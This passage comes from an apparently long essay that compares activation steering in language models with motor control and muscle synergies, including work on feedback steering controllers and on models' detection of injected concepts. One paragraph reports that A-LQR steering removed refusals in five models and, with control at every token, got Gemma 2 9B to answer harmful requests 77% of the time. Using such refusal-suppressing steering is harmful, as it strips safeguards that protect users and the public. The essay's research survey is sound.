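The prompt can also affect whether a model reports an injection it has detected. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into the earlier conversation. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits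 of information, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification.

Detecting steering doesn't necessarily help a model resist or correct it. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injections, and the best model detected 95.5% of the injections. However, the fine-tuned models were consistently easier to steer than the originals.

### Adjusting the strength by feedback

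Steering at a fixed strength is open-loop control, because nothing checks whether the steering worked. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people usually choose the strength by ad hoc tuning. Closed-loop control measures the result and corrects the error. The theory of optimal feedback control proposes that the nervous system does this too.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapted the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is widely used in industry. It adds together three corrections, based on the current error, the total of past errors and the latest change in the error. Suppose the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the three corrections have weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The correction at the third layer is

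0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2) + 0.2 × (2 − 3) = 1.7

The second term increases the correction while an error persists, and the third reduces it when the error is already shrinking. However, Nguyen and colleagues calculate the errors in advance from the average activations of two sets of examples, so the correction doesn't respond to the text the model is processing. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) therefore call the method effectively open-loop in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*.

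Their own method, A-LQR, measures the current activation. It is based on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering, and begins with three calculations for each layer:

1. Calculate the difference in means, pointing from unwanted to wanted text. Its length is μ, and v is the same vector scaled to length 1.
2. Set a target for the amount along v. The target is β = λμ, and the user chooses λ.
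3. Calculate how the layer passes on small changes in its input. These calculations for all the layers together give each layer a matrix K, called the gain, which balances the size of the errors against the size of the corrections.

While the model runs, the controller measures v · h at the last token and adds the correction

u = (β − v · h) Kv

The gain depends on how the layer changes an error. In one dimension, suppose the layer multiplies an error x by a, so that with a correction u the next layer receives an error of ax + u. Minimising (ax + u)² + u² gives u = −ax/2. The best correction is therefore half the size of the original error if the layer leaves the error unchanged (a = 1), the same size if the layer doubles it (a = 2), and a tenth of the size if the layer shrinks it to a fifth (a = 0.2).

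For example, a controller might use the earlier formality direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), with a target of 6 and a gain of one half. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v, so the error is 4 and the controller adds 2v. If the layer changes nothing else, the result is (3.2, 2.6), which has a component of 4 along v. The controller leaves a component of 6 unchanged and reduces a component of 8 by 1.

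For each concept, Kv is a fixed vector at each layer, so the controller adjusts only its strength. Skifstad and colleagues calculate K just once, because they found that a layer passes on small changes in similar ways for different texts. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was about 0.8 out of 1 in early and late layers but lower in the middle ones, where the approximation is rougher.

### The benefit of feedback

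Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and repeated the test five times. The table compares A-LQR with adding a vector of fixed strength. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Toxic text: no steering | Fixed strength | A-LQR | MMLU: no steering | Fixed strength | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 54.5% | 35.8% | 53.6% |
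| Llama 3 8B | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 66.0% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 79.4% | 61.2% | 78.5% |

A-LQR's main advantage here is preserving the models' knowledge. A fixed-strength method that calculates each layer's vector after steering the earlier layers also preserved knowledge. This method reduced toxic text to 0.5% in Gemma and 0.7% in Llama, but had no clear effect in Qwen.

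A-LQR still has side effects. Gemma's text became harder for another language model to predict, a sign of lower fluency. When Skifstad and colleagues steered a 32-billion-weight Qwen model towards truthfulness, its score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85, but its MMLU score fell from 83% to 75%. Users still have to tune λ and the balance between errors and corrections by hand.

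These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback, because A-LQR also differs from the other methods in how it calculates its corrections. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) provides a more direct test in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. It used a controller to bias the models' answers towards a chosen target, then repeated the test with the steering strength held constant.

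| How the strength was set | Bias towards the target | Corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback at each step | 16.7 | 7.8% |
| Constant, at the controller's overall average | 3.5 | 20.8% |
| Constant for each item, at the controller's average for that item | 8.4 | 13.4% |

Without steering, the bias was 1.8. The direction and the average strength were the same in all three conditions, so the difference comes from when the controller applied the steering. Choosing the right strength for each item helped, but adjusting it during generation helped more.

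### What the controller doesn't measure

A-LQR measures only the amount along v at each layer, so it cannot detect changes perpendicular to v. For example, the activations (2, 1) and (6, −2) both have 2 along the formality direction, so the controller treats them identically, although they may lead to very different text. Skifstad and colleagues prove limits on how far the activations can stray from the target, but these limits don't guarantee that the text is relevant or true.

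In tests that steered models to comply with harmful requests, A-LQR eliminated recognisable refusals in all five models, but this did not always produce compliance. Gemma 2 9B usually neither refused nor addressed the request, and gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time. Applying the same control at every token, rather than only the last, raised the rate to 77%.

Other controllers use different measurements. The one in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) keeps a running average of the error over the tokens already written and uses it to decide how often to steer, so a lasting error gets more steering than a brief one. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures the outcome directly in a model that controls a robot. For example, the controller compares the robot's current height with a target of twice its initial height and adjusts selected neurons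 based on the difference. Outcomes such as honesty or relevance are much harder to measure while a model is writing.

Feedback could also make self-correction harder. If a model returned to the question and its activations moved away from the steered topic, a controller like A-LQR would steer more strongly to push them back toward that topic. McKenzie and colleagues used only constant steering, so it is unclear whether Llama could recover from steering that adapts to its activations.

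## Where the comparison with bodies holds and where it fails

The table compares the main experiment in each of the eight cases, two from motor control and six from language models. It refers to the three claims introduced at the beginning: that a few components summarise a system's activity, that a few knobs control a behaviour, and that the system consists of separable modules.

| Case | What researchers counted | How many | Claim tested | Result |
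|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual surgeries on the arm | Muscle synergies | 5 for 19 muscles in a typical reaching study | Module | People learned more slowly when the task needed patterns outside their synergies |
| KINESIS, a pair of simulated legs | Components of the muscle commands | Almost all of 80 | Control | A few components explained most of the variance but did not restore normal performance |
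| Schiffman's cores | Directions in the activations | 1 for verb agreement, up to 143 for indirect objects | Control | Flipping one direction reversed verb agreement |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition | Rank-one parts of the weights | 205 per token, 9,972 in total | Module | Editing one part by hand worked, but removing supposedly unneeded parts could ruin the output |
| Morris and colleagues' adapter | Trained numbers | 13 | Control | Mathematics scores rose, but hardly at all in an independent test of the same model |
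| Wang and colleagues' refusal directions | Directions that induce and suppress refusal | 1 for harmful requests | Control | Five directions failed to suppress another kind of refusal in one model |
| Wurgaft and colleagues' curves | Coordinates of a concept | 1 angle for the days of the week | Control | Steering along the curve stayed closer to normal outputs than steering in a straight line |
| McKenzie and colleagues' self-correction | Features that contribute to recovery | 26 | Module | Removing them reduced recoveries by 27% |

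The counts can't be ranked, because a synergy, a direction and a trained number are different things. But all eight systems have far more adjustable quantities than the task needs, and a few components often describe their activity well without being enough to control it.

De Rugy and colleagues give the clearest figures for this gap. Four synergies for five wrist muscles accounted for 95% of the muscle activity, but the resulting force missed the target by 13.5% of the target distance, compared with 3.6% for the original activity. A single synergy accounted for about half of the activity but produced no net force, because it only tensed opposing muscles against each other. A variance threshold can also overestimate the number of dimensions needed, as it did in Schiffman's smallest networks.

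Bodies and language models could share these features for different reasons. Few researchers have studied both, so most comparisons are inferred from separate experiments.

### Limbs and slow muscles

Some of the low dimensionality of movement comes from the body itself. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas showed with cadaver fingers that joints alone can make muscle activity look synergistic. Muscles also take time to change their force. *Muscle redundancy is greatly reduced by the spatiotemporal nature of neuromuscular control* (Cohn and Valero-Cuevas, 2023) calculates how much this delay restricts a seven-muscle model of the index finger.

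The finger had to press with 10 newtons while the direction of the force turned through 30 degrees. Cohn and Valero-Cuevas divided the task into seven moments, 50 milliseconds apart, so a complete sequence of commands for the seven muscles has 49 numbers. At each moment the muscles must meet four requirements, three for the force and one for the twist at the fingertip, which leaves three spare dimensions. They then limited how much each muscle's activation could change from one moment to the next. With a limit of 12% of full activation, which they consider generous, the muscles could reach only about 7% of the commands that would work at the next moment.

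In the two-finger task, for example, suppose each finger is pressing with 5 newtons and can change its force by at most 1 newton before the next moment. The fingers can then reach only the pairs from (4, 6) to (6, 4), a fifth of the range of solutions from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

The other solutions remain valid, and the fingers can reach them later. A speed limit therefore narrows the range of commands without removing a dimension. In the finger model, a muscle could still change by up to 72% of full activation over the 300 milliseconds, so the limit matters most for rapid changes. In the model, every muscle also has the same speed limit and the finger stays still. Cohn and Valero-Cuevas expect the demands of real movement to narrow the options further.

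These limits make it harder to tell whether a pattern in muscle recordings comes from the nervous system. Salatiello, who defends modularity in the motor system, replies that synergies persist in animals that have lost sensation from the limb, so reflexes against stretching can't be the whole explanation. This answers the argument from reflexes well, but it doesn't rule out the constraints that apply when a limb simply pushes, which the virtual surgeries address better.

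Nothing like a muscle's slowness limits how far a language model's activations can move between one token and the next. The nearest counterpart to that physical limit is probably the text the model has already written, because the model can't change this text and everything it writes next depends on it.

Training also imposes constraints. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) mapped the space around a model's activations for texts in English, Chinese and Greek, and found a separate region, or basin, for each language. The English basin was the largest, and English was the model's main training language. The paper's steering method adjusts its strength for each text so that the activation lands inside a basin.

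Motor cortex seems to have preferred regions too. Salatiello describes experiments that used light to disturb an animal's neural activity while it prepared a movement. The animal made the correct movement if the activity returned to its original region, but if the activity settled in a different region, the animal made the movement associated with that one. In both systems, then, the network itself can restrict its activity, without constraints from limbs. However, a language model's basins depend on its weights, so further training could presumably move them, while practice can't give an elbow a new axis of rotation.

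### Three forces or 50,000 tokens

More varied tasks need more synergies. De Rugy and colleagues simulated 13 muscles producing forces with as little effort as possible. Four synergies accounted for at least 90% of the muscle activity when the targets lay in a plane, but nine were necessary when the targets surrounded the hand in three dimensions. A language model's task is more varied still, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a force at the hand has only three dimensions.

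Language models differ from bodies less than the size of their vocabulary suggests. A model computes the scores for every word in its vocabulary from a much shorter vector, so the scores can't vary independently. Most steering experiments also measure one narrow property of the output, such as whether the model refuses. Finding that one dimension is enough to control that property may therefore have more to do with the choice of property than with the model.

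Loeb (2021), in *How might humans learn to use muscles?*, uses a piano to make a similar argument about synergies. A player can press each of the piano's 88 keys independently, but an analysis of one composition would find far fewer recurring patterns. Adding a composition in another key and genre would greatly increase that number.

For example, a piece that uses only the chords of C major (C, E, G), F major (F, A, C) and G major (G, B, D) contains seven different notes but only three patterns. A tune that plays those seven notes one at a time on the same piano would have seven patterns. *Arnold*'s synergies, which did not transfer between tasks, are consistent with this account. So are the rank-one parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, because the model uses far more of these parts across all its text than at any one token.

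We can inspect a piano's mechanism and see that its keys are independent, but the nervous system might have the equivalent of keys wired together, which weakens the analogy as an argument against synergies. More varied recordings would help distinguish the two possibilities. The case for built-in synergies would be stronger if the number of patterns stopped growing well below the number of muscles, even as people performed very different tasks.

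### Effort, noise and habit

Strong muscle commands use energy and add noise, so some solutions are better for the body than others. Salatiello cites evidence that perceived effort grows roughly with the square of the force, so sharing a force between two fingers feels easier than producing it all with one.

This preference for low effort can itself produce the appearance of synergies. De Rugy and colleagues calculated the least-effort muscle activity for each participant's wrist, treating every muscle as independent. Synergies fitted the calculated activity about as well as they fitted the real recordings, and caused similar aiming errors.

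Stronger muscle commands take more effort and bring more noise, but larger activations have no comparable effect in a language model while it runs. Multiplying by a large activation takes the same amount of computation as multiplying by a small one. The model's output can be random, but ordinary sampling adds this randomness when it picks a token from the final probabilities.

Weight decay is the closest counterpart to effort. It made Schiffman's networks spread a calculation over more dimensions. But it acts during training, while optimal feedback control assumes that a person weighs effort against error throughout a movement.

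Some evidence suggests that people don't compute the best muscle commands either. In *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* (2012), people kept their usual muscle patterns even after experimenters selectively damaged a muscle. When a simulation gave the arm the mechanics of a different posture, people's muscle patterns still tended to suit their actual posture. The paper concludes that the brain may instead recall learned commands that are good enough.

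Loeb likewise holds that habits would make muscle activity low-dimensional without any fixed limit on what the nervous system can do. Loeb also points out that Bernstein called eliminating spare degrees of freedom "the most primitive and inconvenient method", useful only when someone starts to learn a skill.

Effort can still change habits slowly. Loeb describes a monkey that bent and straightened its elbow several hundred times a day. For the first week, it used three elbow muscles in similar ways. It then gradually came to rely more on the two that could accelerate the arm more efficiently. If effort acts mainly through practice, it is more like weight decay than it first appears. A trained network's weights would then correspond to motor habits, although one monkey is weak evidence for such a general comparison.

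Salatiello's view of synergies fits part of this account. Citing simulations, including Berg and colleagues' work with simulated bodies, Salatiello suggests that synergies may quickly lead to a workable solution, though not necessarily the best one. Small adapters may involve a similar trade-off, since they gave one model much of the improvement that full training gave, but gave the mathematical version of that model a far smaller share.

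### Muscles, neurons and features

In a given posture, a muscle pulls in one direction, but a unit in a language model may take part in several unrelated features because of superposition. Units therefore seem much less suitable than muscles as building blocks for control.

A unit's immediate effect is as fixed as a muscle's, because the unit always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. But the model's later layers may use that vector differently in different sentences, whereas mechanics determines how a limb responds to the combined force of its muscles.

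Neurons are therefore a better comparison than muscles. Salatiello writes that many neurons in the motor cortex respond to several features of a movement, such as its direction and the force it requires. Their responses can also change between preparing a movement and carrying it out, so a researcher cannot assign a neuron one fixed meaning.

*Neural Network Models for Spinal Implementation of Muscle Synergies* reports that the spinal neurons that send signals to the motor neurons varied too much to act as a few fixed units. In its simulations, a population with moderate variation could still control muscle activity reliably. A synergy could therefore act on the muscles as a stable unit even if no group of identical neurons produces it. Similarly, a steering direction in a language model might have a predictable effect on the output even if no single component produces it.

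### Access to every part

Researchers who have a model's weights can read and change every number in it, but no experimenter has this kind of access to an animal. For example, electrodes on the skin often miss deep muscles, as Loeb notes, and they pick up signals from neighbouring muscles.

De Rugy and colleagues measured how much missing muscles can matter. They selected eight muscles with largely overlapping functions from a 13-muscle model of the forearm. Even with eight synergies for these eight muscles, the reconstructed force missed by more than 30% of the target distance. With eight muscles chosen to overlap less, the error fell to 3.8%. A researcher with the first set of recordings could have blamed the synergies for errors that came from the missing muscles.

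Ablation is also easier to interpret in a network than in a brain, because the rest of the nervous system adapts after an injury. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* describes stroke patients whose synergies stayed the same, merged or split, depending on the severity of their impairment and the time since the stroke. A language model's weights don't change when someone removes a part, and a researcher can restore the part and run the same text again. Other parts may still compensate within a single run, as the spare rotations did in Schiffman's addition networks.

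Unlike motor scientists, who cannot measure enough of the system, interpretability researchers can measure everything, but they still have to decide which changes are a fair test of what counts as a part. Even though Bushnaq and colleagues knew every weight in their model, the size of their explanation for the word "her" depended on which removal test they used.

### Where modules come from

Salatiello gives several reasons why brains might have become modular. Long nerve fibres use energy, which favours dense local connections. Animals also face changing problems that share subgoals, so it helps to reuse the solution to a subgoal. Artificial networks provide support for both ideas, since they become modular when they are penalised for long connections or when they learn several tasks with parts in common.

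A standard language model learns many related tasks, but its training doesn't penalise connections between distant units. This may be one reason its abilities are hard to separate. Salatiello also cites studies in which ordinary training produced modules that did not match the structure of the task. The mixed results of removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model would fit this pattern.

The evidence for modularity in the motor system is broad, but it concerns several kinds of module. Salatiello argues that optimal feedback control, synergy theory and the dynamical view of motor cortex all rely on specialised components. In optimal feedback control, the components are functions, such as estimating the body's position; in synergy theory, they are muscle patterns; and in the dynamical view, they are patterns of neural activity in different subspaces. A nervous system could have a separate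 module for estimating position and still set each muscle individually. Salatiello accepts that it is unclear whether synergies extracted from ordinary movements correspond to distinct neural modules.

Some engineers have copied synergies deliberately. Cho, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments*, built a controller for a robot arm that pushes, topples and rolls objects it can't grasp. Each of its M modules is a set of network weights, θ₁ to θ_M. A second network examines the scene and the goal and decides how strongly to recruit each one:

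θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Mθ_M

The resulting weights θ define the network that moves the robot. During training, the system developed combinations of modules corresponding to strategies such as reaching, lifting and reorienting. The controller recruits its own modules and changes the mixture as the situation changes, as the nervous system does according to synergy theory. TinyLoRA and ordinary steering vectors lack this flexibility.

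Mixing the weights of two modules does not mix their effects in the same proportion, though. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row. One module has weights (1, 6) and another has (6, 1), so each multiplies the signal by 6. Averaging their weights gives (3.5, 3.5), which multiplies the signal by 12.25, whereas averaging their outputs would still multiply it by 6. The forces of two muscle synergies add up in a fixed posture, so their combined effect is much easier to predict. Training can teach the second network to choose useful mixtures, but a person adjusting the mixtures by hand would not have this help.

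### Steering as electrical stimulation

Steering is closer to electrical stimulation of the nervous system than to voluntary movement. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the experimenter chooses the layer, the position in the text and the strength of the added vector, roughly as a physiologist chooses where to place an electrode and how much current to apply. Prompting is more like asking a person to move, because the model's own layers produce the change in its activations.

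*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) explicitly makes a related comparison, between editing brain scans and stimulating a brain. It describes CorText, a system that feeds brain scans to a language model. When the researchers raised or lowered the scan values associated with particular categories, the content of the text changed in proportion to the strength of the intervention. They call this "in-silico microstimulation". Because the method alters recorded data instead of a living brain, it shows how CorText uses the scans, not how the brain would respond.

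Stimulation can still reveal how a system normally works. Salatiello reports that stimulating the motor cortex produced muscle patterns that closely resembled the synergies in natural behaviour. This comparison is essential because the current could also have produced patterns that the animal never uses.

The same check is possible for steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales a steering vector to the size of the change in the model's activations when it receives correct examples of a task instead of shuffled ones. It also transplants the model's own activation. A vector that works only at several times the natural size could be useful for control but would be weak evidence about how the model normally performs the task. In another experiment, the researchers overwrote a value in the activations, and the model applied the correct next step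 to the new value. This is stronger evidence than a changed answer, because later computation used the new value as it would use one the model had computed itself.

Matching the size of a natural change may not be enough. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) warns that steering could move activations to the right place along the dimensions for a language while degrading them along others. The model would then write in the intended language, but from a state it never reaches without steering.

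Steering differs from electrical stimulation, and some of the differences favor steering. Current from an electrode excites whichever neurons are nearby, while a steering vector changes each activation it is added to by an exact amount. The vector also usually comes from the model's own activity on chosen examples, so it is more likely than an arbitrary current to follow a pattern the system already uses.

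Bodies, however, handle interference much better. Most of the pistol shooters in Latash's example adjusted to the rubber band at once, while Llama 3.3 70B rarely recovered from constant steering. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the researchers chose a steering strength that would spoil the model's first attempt. But people spend their lives moving under unexpected loads, whereas ordinary language model training never alters the activations from outside. A model trained with such disturbances might correct for them more often, which would also make it harder to steer.
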